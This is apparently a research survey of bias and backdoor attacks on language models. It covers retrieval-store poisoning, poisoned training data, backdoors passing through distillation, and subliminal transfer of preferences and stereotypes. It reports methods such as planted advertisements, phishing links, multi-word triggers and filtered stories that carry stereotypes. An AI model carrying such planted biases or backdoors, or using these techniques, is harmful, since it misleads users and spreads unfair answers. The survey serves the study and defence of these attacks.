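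They measured stance geometrically. For each question they took passages with different views and found the direction *u* along which the passages' embeddings differed most. The polarisation score of a text *d* is its position along that direction, and the bias is the change in the reply's score after the attack:

*PS*(*d*) = *u* · *E*(*d*)

*B* = *PS*(reply with planted passages) − *PS*(reply without them)

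The scores ranked the stances of 350 passages in nearly the same order as GPT-5.2 did (rank correlation 0.91). The planted passages shifted the stance of replies from Llama-3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1 by similar amounts, even though the prompt included an instruction to think critically about the retrieved text. The shifts were smaller in two other datasets whose questions left less room for opinion. Because the score has no natural unit, the size of a shift doesn't indicate how many replies switched to the opposite stance or whether a reader would notice the change.

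Wu and Saxena also ran the passages through an automatic fact-checker, which could not judge about 70% of the sentences in both the planted and the genuine passages. Of the sentences it could judge, it rated 73% to 79% of the planted ones as supported, compared with 63% of the genuine ones. A filter that removed the lowest-scoring passages would therefore have tended to remove genuine passages first. The checker marked some planted sentences as false, though it can misjudge a sentence taken out of context, so the planted passages are better described as "true or plausible" than as "true".

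A fact-checker can compare a false statement with a reliable source, but one-sidedness is often visible only when you read several passages together. Suppose Gibble has 100 genuine reviews, 60 favourable and 40 complaints. If a shopping assistant retrieves five favourable ones, each review is honest, but the set leaves out the complaints. Five reviews picked at random would all be favourable about 7% of the time, so a single slanted answer does not prove that anyone interfered.

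Judging the slant also requires a standard of balance. Here the 60 to 40 split provides one, but there is no agreed figure for how many passages should support stricter carbon rules. Wu and Saxena avoid the problem by comparing replies before and after their own attack. A company running a chatbot usually has no clean copy of the web to compare with. It also can't treat every one-sided page as an attack, since campaigners, companies and governments publish such pages openly. For example, a chatbot asked about a territorial dispute may retrieve state media that sincerely presents its government's position.

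### Unfair answers about social groups

An attacker can also try to make a system treat social groups differently. In BiasRAG, which Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues presented in *Your RAG is Unfair* (2025), the attacker tampers with the retriever. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks, the attacker poisons the training of the query encoder, which turns a question into an embedding. Questions that contain a trigger then get embeddings close to those of a chosen group and of biased ideas about it. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024, since updated), another survey, says the attack also puts biased associations into the store.

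BiasRAG therefore requires more access than the other attacks. Someone who can only publish web pages cannot alter a company's query encoder, although a developer might download a poisoned one. The attack combines planted documents with a backdoor in the encoder, similar to those described for language models, so a company that inspected only its documents could miss the backdoor.

The attack in *Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) plants biased documents without changing the retriever, then adds the system's biased replies to the store as further documents. In the experiments, replies became markedly more unfair. But *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that retrieval can make answers less fair without any attacker, even with clean datasets. A gap between groups in a system's answers is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless someone has tested the same system without the suspect documents.

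### Differences between test stores and working systems

The attacks were easier than the size of these stores suggests, because only documents about the same subject compete for a place in the top few results. ProCon.org has about 30 passages per subject, so the three to ten documents altered for *FlippedRAG* were between a tenth and a third of the arguments available. Wu and Saxena's main store had about ten genuine pages per question, and they planted up to ten more. On the open web, a planted document may compete with thousands of pages about vaccines but very few about a shop as obscure as Gibble, so these results probably apply best to subjects that few people have written about.

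*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the PoisonedRAG attack works only if the retrieved texts include more planted passages than passages with the correct answer. The 48% success rate with one planted passage in five is consistent with this, because some of the other four may not have contained the answer. The number of genuine passages is therefore a poor measure of how safe a system is if those passages contain nothing useful about the question.

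The attackers also knew the questions in advance. To test how much this helped, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question after they had planted the passages. Success fell from 97% to 87% in one store and from 91% to 79% in another, so exact wording helped the attacker but was not essential. *Topic-FlipRAG* covers a wider range of questions, but its attack still took the list of test questions as input.

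Work from 2026 suggests that early success rates overstate how well these attacks work on more realistic systems. *Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks fail once a system preprocesses its documents, as it may do with long pages. Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that compares each candidance passage with the question more closely to choose the final few. According to *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), attacks that work very well without a reranker are much less successful with one. Both papers also develop stronger attacks, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) tries to succeed with only one planted document per question.

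The weakness extends beyond one attack or design. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of thirteen attacks and seven defences in which a range of systems proved broadly susceptible. It also cites SafeRAG, a set of tests whose categories include "soft ads", which resemble the Gibble campaign.

GPT-4.1 was the newest model that answered questions in the four main experiments, so their exact rates may not hold for current models. None of the four experiments planted documents in a live search engine. Chen and colleagues tried ChatGPT's web search in March 2025 while preparing *FlippedRAG*, but only to confirm that it would copy out the passages it had retrieved. Evidence that people have manipulated live AI search comes from audits and incident reports.

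### Comparison with poisoned training data

None of the four main experiments included a training attack alongside the retrieval attack, so comparing the two attacks requires combining separate results with what is known about how the two kinds of system work.

| | Poison in a retrieval store | Poison in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One to ten documents per question or subject in most tests, plus the work of making them rank | From 20 samples for a narrow refusal to about 100 million tokens for planted beliefs |
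| Speed | Takes effect once the search software indexes the document | Takes effect after a training run that includes the text |
| Persistence | Lasts until someone removes the document or better ones outrank it | Lasts as long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it |
| Visibility to the user | The system can show a link to the document | The answer does not show which training text shaped it |
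| Removal | Delete the document | Retrain the model, or train it further and risk leaving some of the bias |

Retrieval poisoning takes little effort per question but has little effect on questions the attacker didn't target. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 untargeted questions, the system retrieved planted passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. Training can spread a bias much further, even to other topics. GPT-3.5, for example, became right-leaning on science after training on answers about race. An attacker may therefore do better with retrieval poisoning to promote one product, and with training data to spread a general political slant.

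Deleting a document is easy only after someone has identified it. Until then, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes, planted content can persist across questions and sessions, and the attacker can republish it elsewhere with about the same effort. Links help a user who opens them and finds a false claim, but they help less when five links that look independent lead to pages by the same author, or when every statement on those pages is accurate. Deleting the document also doesn't change the answers the system has already given. If a developer has saved those answers as training data for another model, that model can learn the bias even though the document is gone.

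## Experiments in which a student model inherits a planted bias

Chaudhari and colleagues found that the Gibble advertisement passed from a teacher to a student trained on its replies, and that the student advertised more often than its teacher. Other researchers, most of them working with backdoors, have found that planted behaviour often disappears during distillation. Much of the difference is due to how often the developer's prompts bring out the planted behaviour in the teacher.

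### The Gibble experiment

Chaudhari and colleagues took their data from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of 1,616 language tasks. They trained the teacher, Gemma2-9B, on 10,000 samples, 500 from each of 20 tasks. The teacher then answered 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks, and the student, Gemma2-2B, trained on those answers. The simulated attacker could only add samples to the teacher's training set, but knew what kinds of prompt the student's developers would use and built the poisoned samples from prompts of those kinds.

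In the targeted version of the attack, all 25 poisoned samples were summaries of product reviews. In the untargeted version, 50 samples covered a mixture of the student's tasks. The team counted a reply as biased if it mentioned Gibble, unless the user had asked about the company. They used 500 test prompts and averaged the results over three runs.

| Attack | Test prompts | Biased replies, teacher | Biased replies, student |
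|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 25 samples | Review summaries | 69.4% (± 9.8) | 76.9% (± 7.2) |
| Targeted, 25 samples | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Untargeted, 50 samples | The student's ten tasks | 69.2% (± 5.2) | 73.6% (± 4.0) |
| Untargeted, 50 samples | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% (± 2.8) | 33.4% (± 6.1) |

Unpoisoned models never advertised Gibble. The poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The targeted bias stayed within its task, since neither model advertised when summarising film reviews or food descriptions.

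The teacher's 20 clean tasks included none of the student's ten, so the 25 poisoned samples were the teacher's only examples of the target task. The poisoning rate was therefore 100% within that task, although it was only 0.25% overall. A company with thousands of clean review summaries in its data might be much harder to attack, but the team did not test this.

### Other biases, models and training methods

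The team planted five more biases, this time distilling Gemma2-9B into Qwen2-7B, a model from a different family. They also adjusted all the weights of both models instead of training LoRA add-ons, which rules out LoRA as the cause of the effect.

| Planted bias | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| A phishing link in review summaries | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Children's poems set in the United States | 76.0% | 89.0% |
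| Meat dishes suggested in recipe summaries | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Predictable random numbers in password code | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| An unverified software library in code | 58.0% | 77.0% |

The researchers used poems and recipes in place of political narratives, which their organisation did not let them test. The substitute is imperfect because a planted political opinion would compete with a great deal of contrary training text, whereas hardly any other training text would steer a model away from setting a poem in Texas.

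The advertisement also passed between model families. A Qwen2-14B teacher advertised in 93.2% of review summaries, a Qwen2-7B student in 95.6% and a Gemma2-2B student in 97.2%. When the team distilled Gemma2-9B into Qwen2-7B, the rate rose from 55.6% to 74.6%. The models need not be related, because the teacher's replies contain the advertisement itself. Whether the models are related matters more when a bias passes through text unrelated to it.

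Logit distillation, which used the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position, gave mixed results. The student's rate was 4.2 points higher than with text distillation in the targeted attack, but lower on unseen tasks (32.8% compared with 36.6%). Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the teacher's probabilities preserve more of the bias than its text does, but these figures support that only weakly.

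### Why the student can exceed the teacher

In the main targeted experiment, the student's rate was 7.5 points above the teacher's, but the error ranges overlap (59.6% to 79.2% for the teacher, 69.7% to 84.1% for the student). If the ranges reflect standard deviations over the three runs, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so chance could easily explain the rise. Comparing each student with its own teacher would be a better test, but that can't be done with the published averages.

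Amplification on the target task is probably real. The figures of 69.4% and 76.9% could not establish it alone, but the student also had a higher rate than its teacher in all eight further comparisons on a targeted task, three with different pairs of models and five with different biases. The increases ranged from 2.4 to 25.6 percentage points. If students were as likely to fall below their teachers as to exceed them, eight increases out of eight would happen about once in 256 attempts. The evidence is slightly weaker than that because two of the comparisons share a teacher.

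On unseen tasks, the ranges are far apart. The paper's largest multiple, 29 times, comes from another pair of models, in which the rate rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. The multiple is so large partly because the starting rate was so low.

Chaudhari and colleagues measured these rises without isolating a cause. They argue that poison spread over varied tasks teaches the student to advertise in tasks it has never met. The make-up of the two training sets offers a simpler explanation. The number of biased replies in the student's training set is

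*B* = *N* × *q* × *r*

where *N* is the number of distillation prompts, *q* is the share of them that can bring out the bias, and *r* is the teacher's rate of biased replies to those prompts. In the untargeted attack, every one of the student's tasks could bring out the advertisement, so *B* is about 5,000 × 1 × 0.692 = 3,460. Roughly 69% of the student's training replies advertised Gibble, compared with 0.5% of the teacher's. The teacher had also trained on 20 tasks without any advertising, and the student had none. It would be surprising if the student had not advertised more widely.

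The targeted attack fits this explanation. Review summaries were one of the student's ten tasks, so *B* is about 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.694 = 347, and the other nine tasks supplied thousands of replies without advertisements. The student did not advertise outside review summaries. Clarke and colleagues' work on clean data also supports the explanation, since ordinary examples can confine a planted behaviour to a narrow set of inputs.

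If the explanation is right, a student trained on the same mixture of advertisements and ordinary replies would behave similarly even if people had written every word. Chaudhari and colleagues did not train such a student, but Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, did so for a backdoor. Their teachers refused a request if it contained a rare string, and 150 of the 3,000 distillation prompts contained that string. They measured

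*S* = (refusal rate with the exact trigger) − (average refusal rate with six similar strings)

so a value near 1 means a precise backdoor. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, distilled Llama students scored 0.910. Students trained on human-written replies, with the refusal added to the 150 triggered prompts, scored 0.886. The figures for Gemma were 0.805 and 0.771. In these two families, the students had little need of a teacher to acquire the backdoor.

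The smallest student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, did need a teacher. It scored 0.513 after distillation and 0.013 without a teacher. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model learns another model's style more easily than human prose, which leaves more capacity for learning the few poisoned examples. They also found that distillation can narrow the range of prompts that trigger a behaviour. The Qwen teachers refused after almost any two-letter string at the end of a prompt, while their students refused 95% of the time after the exact trigger and 44% of the time after similar strings. A student's data can therefore either widen or narrow the range of prompts that trigger a planted behaviour.

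The makeup of the training set does not fully explain the smaller rise on review summaries. The student trained on about 347 summaries with an advertisement and 153 without, and a perfect imitator would reproduce that ratio. Part of the excess may arise because the models always chose the most probable next token in the main tests. If the student learned that an advertisement follows a review 70% of the time, but not which reviews get one, always choosing the likelier continuation would produce an advertisement every time. When the models instead chose at random among likely tokens, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 10.2 points to 8.0 with one method and 4.6 with another.

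Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found a related exaggeration in models that sort images or texts into categories. In most of their language tests, where the teacher was confident, the student was more confident still, even when the two models were the same size. They analysed the effect mathematically for linear regression. Training picks up strong patterns in data before weak ones, and after a time *t* the teacher has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of a pattern with strength λ. A student trained for the same time on the teacher's predictions learns only that fraction of what the teacher learned:

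student's fraction = (1 − e^(−λ*t*))²

For a strong pattern with λ*t* = 3, the fraction is 95% in the teacher and 90% in the student. For a weak pattern with λ*t* = 0.5, it is 39% in the teacher and 15% in the student. The student therefore relies more on the strong pattern relative to the weak one than the teacher does. If advertising is the strong pattern in review summaries and the exceptions are weak ones, the student would make fewer exceptions than the teacher. This is a conjecture, because Nagarajan and colleagues studied classification from the teacher's probabilities, not text generation.

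Even without an attacker, a student model may amplify whatever bias remains in its teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examines models trained to avoid biases that nobody planted, and reports that students ended up more biased than their teachers.

### Backdoors that disappear in distillation

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing backdoors in Llama-2 teacher models. Each backdoor made the teacher more likely to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The team distilled the teachers into clean Llama-2 models by training these students to match the teachers' probabilities on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions. With the trigger present, no student complied with more than 5.7% of harmful requests.

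Five of the six backdoors worked only 10% to 37% of the time in the teacher, so there was little for the student to inherit. The sixth is better evidence because it worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher but 2.0% of the time in the student.

De Muri and colleagues attribute these failures to the rarity of the triggers, whose words appeared in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all. Attackers pick rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, which also means a distiller's prompts rarely set it off. The kind of behaviour probably matters too, because a backdoor that removes refusals changes little in the reply to a harmless request, even when the trigger is present. Neither obstacle applies to the Gibble advertisement, which has no trigger.

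The team then designed a trigger from three words, each common in distillation data, that seldom occur together. The teacher's replies to ordinary prompts looked normal, but a single trigger word slightly raised the probability of the planted behaviour, and logit distillation passed on these small shifts. When the planted behaviour was answering in French, the students did so for 50% to 69% of triggered prompts and at most 3.3% of others. Transfer increased with the share of prompts that contained at least one trigger word. Results for harmful requests were less clear, because some students lost their safety training even without the trigger. The attacker also has to control the teacher's training, rather than just plant a few samples, and anticipate the kind of data that developers will use.

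Even a backdoor with a rare trigger can pass from teacher to student if the distillation prompts include the full trigger. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own replies and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. They made their triggered prompts the same way as those used to plant the backdoor in the teacher. With the trigger in 0.5% of prompts, the student's backdoor worked in 32% to 72% of tests, depending on the models. With the trigger in 2% of prompts, it worked in 89.2% (± 8.8) of tests for one teacher-student pair, compared with 53% to 62% for three conventional methods. A planted preference for a chosen target, which is closer to bias in the sense used here, also passed to the student.

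The backdoor still passed to the student when Fu and colleagues removed every harmful reply that the student wrote during training. It largely disappeared when they removed the differences between the teacher's probabilities for triggered prompts and for matching clean prompts. A count of biased replies, such as *B*, therefore underestimates the risk whenever the student trains on probabilities, and a developer could inspect all the text without finding anything wrong.

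### Poison in synthetic data

Synthetic data usually consists of text alone, so the number of replies containing planted content matters more there. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned 2% of the training data for an 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model and then had it answer ordinary prompts. In one test, the model gave a planted false value for the mathematical constant *e* every time they asked for it, but only 0.22% of its replies to the ordinary prompts contained that value. Traces of five existing backdoors appeared in at most 0.45% of replies.

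This is because *q* was tiny. Liang and colleagues searched large public prompt collections for the subjects of their poison, which included Donald Trump and the best technology company. No more than 0.24% of the prompts in any collection were relevant. They argue that more poison would not help an attacker, since it can raise *r* to 100% at most and doesn't affect which prompts a developer chooses.

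This argument is less reassuring for large datasets. The Tulu-3 collection has 939,343 prompts, so shares of 0.09% and 0.24% amount to about 850 and 2,250 prompts. If a teacher gave a biased answer to each, its student would train on more biased replies than the roughly 347 that transferred the Gibble advertisement, with no unbiased replies on the same subject to offset them. The experiments used training sets of 4,000 or 5,000 samples, in which the same shares give at most about a dozen relevant prompts. As with poisoned training data, it is uncertain whether the number or the share of biased replies matters.

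Liang and colleagues also raised *q* by putting the planted statement inside replies on unrelated subjects, so that the model would repeat it whatever the user asked. A claim that OpenAI is the best technology company then appeared in up to 88% of synthetic replies, compared with 0.06% for ordinary poison. When the team retrained a model on its predecessor's output for several generations, the success rate of ordinary poison dropped sharply after the first generation, while the success rate of embedded poison held steady or rose.

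That success makes the attack conspicuous, because anyone who read a few dozen answers to mathematics questions would notice that most of them praised OpenAI. When the team used a language model to blend the statement into the surrounding text, the false value of *e* appeared in 14% of replies instead of 57%. An attacker who relies on visible text has to choose between a bias that reaches many kinds of prompt and one that is hard to notice. The targeted Gibble attack mostly avoids this trade-off because it aims at a task the student's developers are likely to include. A company distilling a shopping assistant will ask its teacher for many review summaries, and the student could pick up the advertisement from a teacher that seems unbiased on everything else.

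## Experiments in which the bias travels through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from text that the teacher wrote but that has no visible connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a liking for owls passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. A company that distils a shopping assistant could find the Gibble advertisement by reading the teacher's replies, because the name appears in them, but text that transfers a trait subliminally gives a reader no such clue. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with ordinary prose and computer code in place of numbers, and with politicians, religions and social stereotypes in place of owls.

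### Animals and numbers

The basic experiment uses two copies of one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave the first copy, the teacher, a system prompt expressing an obsession with an animal such as the cat. They had it continue short sequences of three-digit numbers and discarded any reply containing anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned the second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the teacher's system prompt. To test the student, they asked about its favourite animal in 50 wordings and counted how often it named the teacher's animal.

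*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a student in the original study chose the owl 48 percentage points more often than the untouched model did. Cloud and colleagues also passed on general misbehaviour through numbers, even after removing numbers with negative associations. Clarke and colleagues used the same effect to make a student answer in German through lists of numbers.

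The effect is inconsistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, Cloud and colleagues found it for the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. By changing the rank of the LoRA add-on, Nief and colleagues also found it for the eagle, owl and wolf, but not for the dolphin, and they found no transfer in Llama 3.1. The training method can also matter greatly. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. With a rank-1 add-on, the student named the cat 87% of the time. When the team adjusted all the weights instead, the figure was 3%. With 500,000 sequences, both methods transferred the preference strongly. The two later teams disagree about how much LoRA contributes to the effect.

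The system prompt matters too. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen. Nief and colleagues' untouched model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. A student with a rank-32 add-on, trained with the default prompt, named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt, but only 12.9% of the time without any system prompt. The default prompt thus worked rather like a backdoor trigger. A company that runs such a student under its own system prompt might see little of the planted preference.

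Two further findings limit what an attacker could predict. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, a restriction that did not apply to the visible Gibble advertisement. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to give the teacher's answer or a related one, so a student whose teacher's favourite colour is emerald might come to favour a similar green.

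### Paraphrases with a fixed meaning

According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues got their strongest effect with lists of random numbers, which few developers would use to train an assistant. Prose is closer to real training data but harder to study, because a teacher model with a bias toward dolphins may write more about the sea, and its text would then be related to the bias.

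Gisler and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the meaning of the text in advance. They had one model write 1,000 descriptive sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A teacher, GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt expressing love for an animal, then paraphrased each sentence several times. A third model scored each paraphrase's fidelity from 0 to 1, and they kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and contained no words associated with the animal. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases.

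Fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a model's answers about favourites, so the team also trained a control student on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt. They measured

transfer = (1 ÷ 50) × Σⱼ [ *p*ⱼ(biased teacher) − *p*ⱼ(neutral teacher) ]

where *p*ⱼ is the share of 200 answers to question *j* that name the animal. Transfer was 19.1 percentage points for the dolphin and 11.1 for the eagle. It was only 2.6 for the elephant and 2.1 for the wolf, and the 3.6 points for the owl could be chance. Gisler and colleagues suggest that more varied sentences might have produced larger effects. Feng and colleagues' work with numbers supports this, because repeating a small dataset up to 40 times did less for most of their students than adding new examples.

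In a second experiment, the teachers paraphrased sentences that insulted the animals they were supposed to love. The students still came to prefer those animals, by 18.1 points for the dolphin and 12.8 for the eagle. After a second model had checked the paraphrases, the researchers found softened or reversed sentiment in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin sentences and 0.1% of the eagle ones.

Training a model on paraphrased insults about dolphins apparently doesn't teach it to dislike them, so the hidden preference may have had little hostility to overcome. A student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults named the dolphin in 34.4% of its answers, compared with 31.8% for the untouched model, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer still can't assume that text critical of a subject is free of a hidden bias in its favour, but the experiment doesn't show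 whether stronger opposing text, such as a model's own reasons for disliking dolphins, would cancel the effect.

The published significance tests also compare answers across the 50 questions, so they do not show how much the result would vary if the teacher wrote a new set of paraphrases. In their number experiments, Nief and colleagues found that this kind of variation mattered much more than variation between training runs on the same data.

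### Stereotypes in stories and code

Cho and colleagues moved from pet preferences to social bias, trying to transmit four main stereotypes: that Muslims are dangerous, that poor people are lazy, that Black people are more athletic than intelligent, and that men are better leaders. They first fine-tuned the teacher on risky advice about an unrelated subject, which weakened its safety training. The teacher then wrote stories and code under a system prompt that asserted one of the stereotypes.

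Filters removed every text that named the target group or that another model flagged as alluding to it. Each batch had 6,653 stories, and the filters removed between about a tenth and about half of them, so some teachers' raw writing was far from neutral. The team trained each student on up to 3,700 of the remaining stories, or on a larger set of code samples. In the main experiments, the student started from the same base model as its teacher.

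To measure the result, they used BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering. In its ambiguous questions, the text gives too little information for an answer. For example, a rich man and a poor man might both be near a shop when something goes missing, and the question is who took it. The model can choose either man or "unknown", and only "unknown" is correct. The raw bias looks only at the wrong answers:

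β = [ *n*(stereotype) − *n*(anti-stereotype) ] ÷ [ *n*(stereotype) + *n*(anti-stereotype) ]

The reported score then takes account of how often the model answers wrongly:

score = β × (1 − accuracy) × 100

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype in 14 and goes against it in 6. Then β is (14 − 6) ÷ 20 = 0.4, and the score is 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8. After further training, the model answers "unknown" to only 30, follows the stereotype in 49 and goes against it in 21. Now β is (49 − 21) ÷ 70, which is still 0.4, but the score is 0.4 × 0.7 × 100 = 28. The score has risen by 20 points, although the model still follows the stereotype in 70% of the answers that aren't "unknown".

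The higher score still matters, because a user would now get 49 stereotyped answers instead of 14. But in this example the score rose because the model became less cautious, which many kinds of fine-tuning could cause, not because it learned a stronger stereotype from its teacher.

Training on the filtered stories raised the average score in all three model families. For each stereotype, Cho and colleagues' main table reports the largest increase at any tested stage of training, and different stereotypes peaked at different stages. A developer would stop training at one stage, so increases at a fixed stage are more informative.

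| Student trained on stories | Average of the peaks | After 3 passes | After 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.2 | +21.5 | +22.0 |
| Mistral-7B | +19.5 | +19.3 | +17.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +16.4 | +13.5 | +15.5 |

Choosing the peaks therefore exaggerates the effect of the stories by a few points at most. The choice matters more for code, where the average peaks were 15.8 for Llama, 2.5 for Mistral and 5.5 for OLMo. Llama's average increase from code was 13.2 after three passes but 4.5 after six.

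A loss of caution can't explain the largest result, the rise in Llama's score on questions about Muslims from 2.4 to 48.8. The untouched model answered "unknown" to roughly 30% to 40% of ambiguous questions, so its β was about 0.04. If it had stopped answering "unknown" altogether and nothing else had changed, its score would have been about 4. In seven of the other eleven combinations of model and stereotype, the starting score was zero or negative, and lower accuracy alone could not have made it positive. In the other four (Mistral on poverty, and OLMo on poverty, race and leadership), lower accuracy could account for some or all of the rise.

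The published scores for Muslims all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 82, so that part of the test probably contains 82 questions. If so, Llama's increase of 46.3 points is a net change of 38 answers, far more than chance would produce. With so few questions, though, a difference of several points between two models could easily be due to chance.

### The conditions for transmitting a stereotype

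Cho and colleagues tested the two ingredients of their method separately on Llama, with these average changes in the score:

| Teacher that wrote the stories | With the stereotype in its system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened safety training | +21.5 | +4.7 |
| Ordinary safety training | −3.4 | +0.9 |

They attribute about 78% of the effect to the system prompt, because removing it lowers the increase in bias from 21.5 to 4.7. That percentage is hard to interpret because the transfer required both the prompt and a biased teacher. When the same prompt was used with an ordinary teacher, bias fell slightly.

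Cho and colleagues argue that these conditions are easy to meet in practice. That is true for someone who deliberately builds a dataset and uploads it for others to use, because they control the teacher completely. Whether it holds for a company that distils a mainstream assistant is less clear, since the assistant's safety training is normally intact. The experiment gives no evidence that such an assistant would pass on a stereotype by accident.

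The bias was fairly specific to its target. After three passes, Llama's score for Muslims had risen by 31.7 points, while the average for other religions had fallen by 3.0. The leadership stereotype was less specific. The score rose by 16.0 points for men and by an average of 8.4 for the other gender groups.

The bias also appeared when the student models wrote freely. GPT-4o judged about a fifth of the untouched Llama's answers to be biased. For students trained on the filtered stories, that share was higher by 26 percentage points for religion, 50 for race and 62 for poverty. Asked about typical careers, one student wrote that African Americans tend to excel in sports and music, while the untouched model gave an answer without stereotypes. These results matter more than the multiple-choice scores because free-form answers are closer to what a user would read.

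The team then tried to plant opposite ideas, for example that poor people are diligent, but this raised the corresponding share by only 2.4 to 4.6 points. Cho and colleagues take even these small shifts as evidence that the method injects a new bias rather than merely bringing out an old one. But the size of the gap between the two results suggests that much of the effect comes from associations the model already had. Stereotypes about race and poverty occur throughout the text that models learn from, and a slight influence may be enough to make a model express them.

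The kind of text also mattered. Worked solutions to mathematics problems did not transmit the bias, and no student showed an increase above 2.5 points. Cho and colleagues suggest that mathematics leaves a writer little freedom to express a tendency. That is plausible, but their maths data came from a 70-billion-weight Llama and a 32-billion-weight Qwen, not from copies of the smaller students' own base models, and this mismatch alone could have weakened the transfer.

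There is good reason to suspect this, because using a teacher from a different model family greatly weakened the effect of the stories. After three passes, Mistral's average score rose by 19.3 points with stories from a Mistral teacher but by 6.6 with stories from a Llama teacher. OLMo's rose by 13.5 with stories from an OLMo teacher and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. Religion was an exception, because Llama's stories eventually raised the score for Muslims by about 23 points in both Mistral and Qwen3-32B, a larger model that had answered "unknown" to nearly every question before training.

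### Transfer between model families

Weak transfer between model families would limit the danger considerably, because a person who uploads a dataset can't choose which model others will train on it. Cloud and colleagues had found almost no transfer when they trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) obtained much more transfer by having the teacher answer ordinary instructions. Their teachers, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, wrote short answers to requests from the Alpaca dataset under a system prompt that favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The team removed answers that referred to the target and any that another model flagged as favourable towards it.

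Each student answered 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, religion or country. In nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, the student named the target much more often than a student trained on clean answers. In one set of runs, GPT-4.1 trained on Gemma's answers named the target 80% of the time for Reagan, 64% for Catholicism, 50% for the United Kingdom and 33% for Stalin. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, the datasets it wrote to favour Stalin had little effect, perhaps because it had not adopted the attitude itself.

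The strength of the transfer was hard to predict. Draganov and colleagues later added three student models and trained them on 20,000 of Gemma-3's answers for each target. Students trained on clean answers never named either target.

| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Qwen was the most susceptible student for one target and the least susceptible for the other. Gemma-4 barely acquired the pro-Reagan bias, even though it comes from the same developer as the teacher. A developer who tested a dataset on one model, or for one kind of bias, would learn little about how it affects other models or whether it transfers other biases.

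It is debatable whether this counts as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post about the method, says it "isn't strictly subliminal", because answers to open-ended requests keep some association with the target. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data. In the Gisler experiment the teacher could change only the wording, whereas here it chose what to write. The preference may cross between model families through faint hints in the content, which any model could pick up.

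The results for different kinds of request fit that account. A student trained on 5,000 answers to very open-ended requests, such as those for a story, named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for a student trained on 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended requests. The teacher's bias can affect more of what it writes when it can write almost anything than when it must supply a date or a sum.

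A model's existing biases also seem to matter. Draganov and colleagues tried to instill a preference for each of 30 public figures in three sizes of Gemma-3. They succeeded for a large share of the figures, and for more in the larger models. The preference tended to increase more for figures that a model already favored, although this pattern was weak in the largest model.

The planted liking could also depend on a trigger. In one version, half of the 50,000 training samples paired subtly pro-Reagan wording in the request with subtly pro-Catholic wording in the answer. The students then named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. The reverse pairing was much less effective.

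### Mixed datasets and everyday questions

In most of these experiments, the biased teacher wrote every answer in the dataset. This is a fair model of a company that distils a single teacher, but not of an outsider who adds a few samples to a large collection. Clarke and colleagues cite a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminates subliminal learning.

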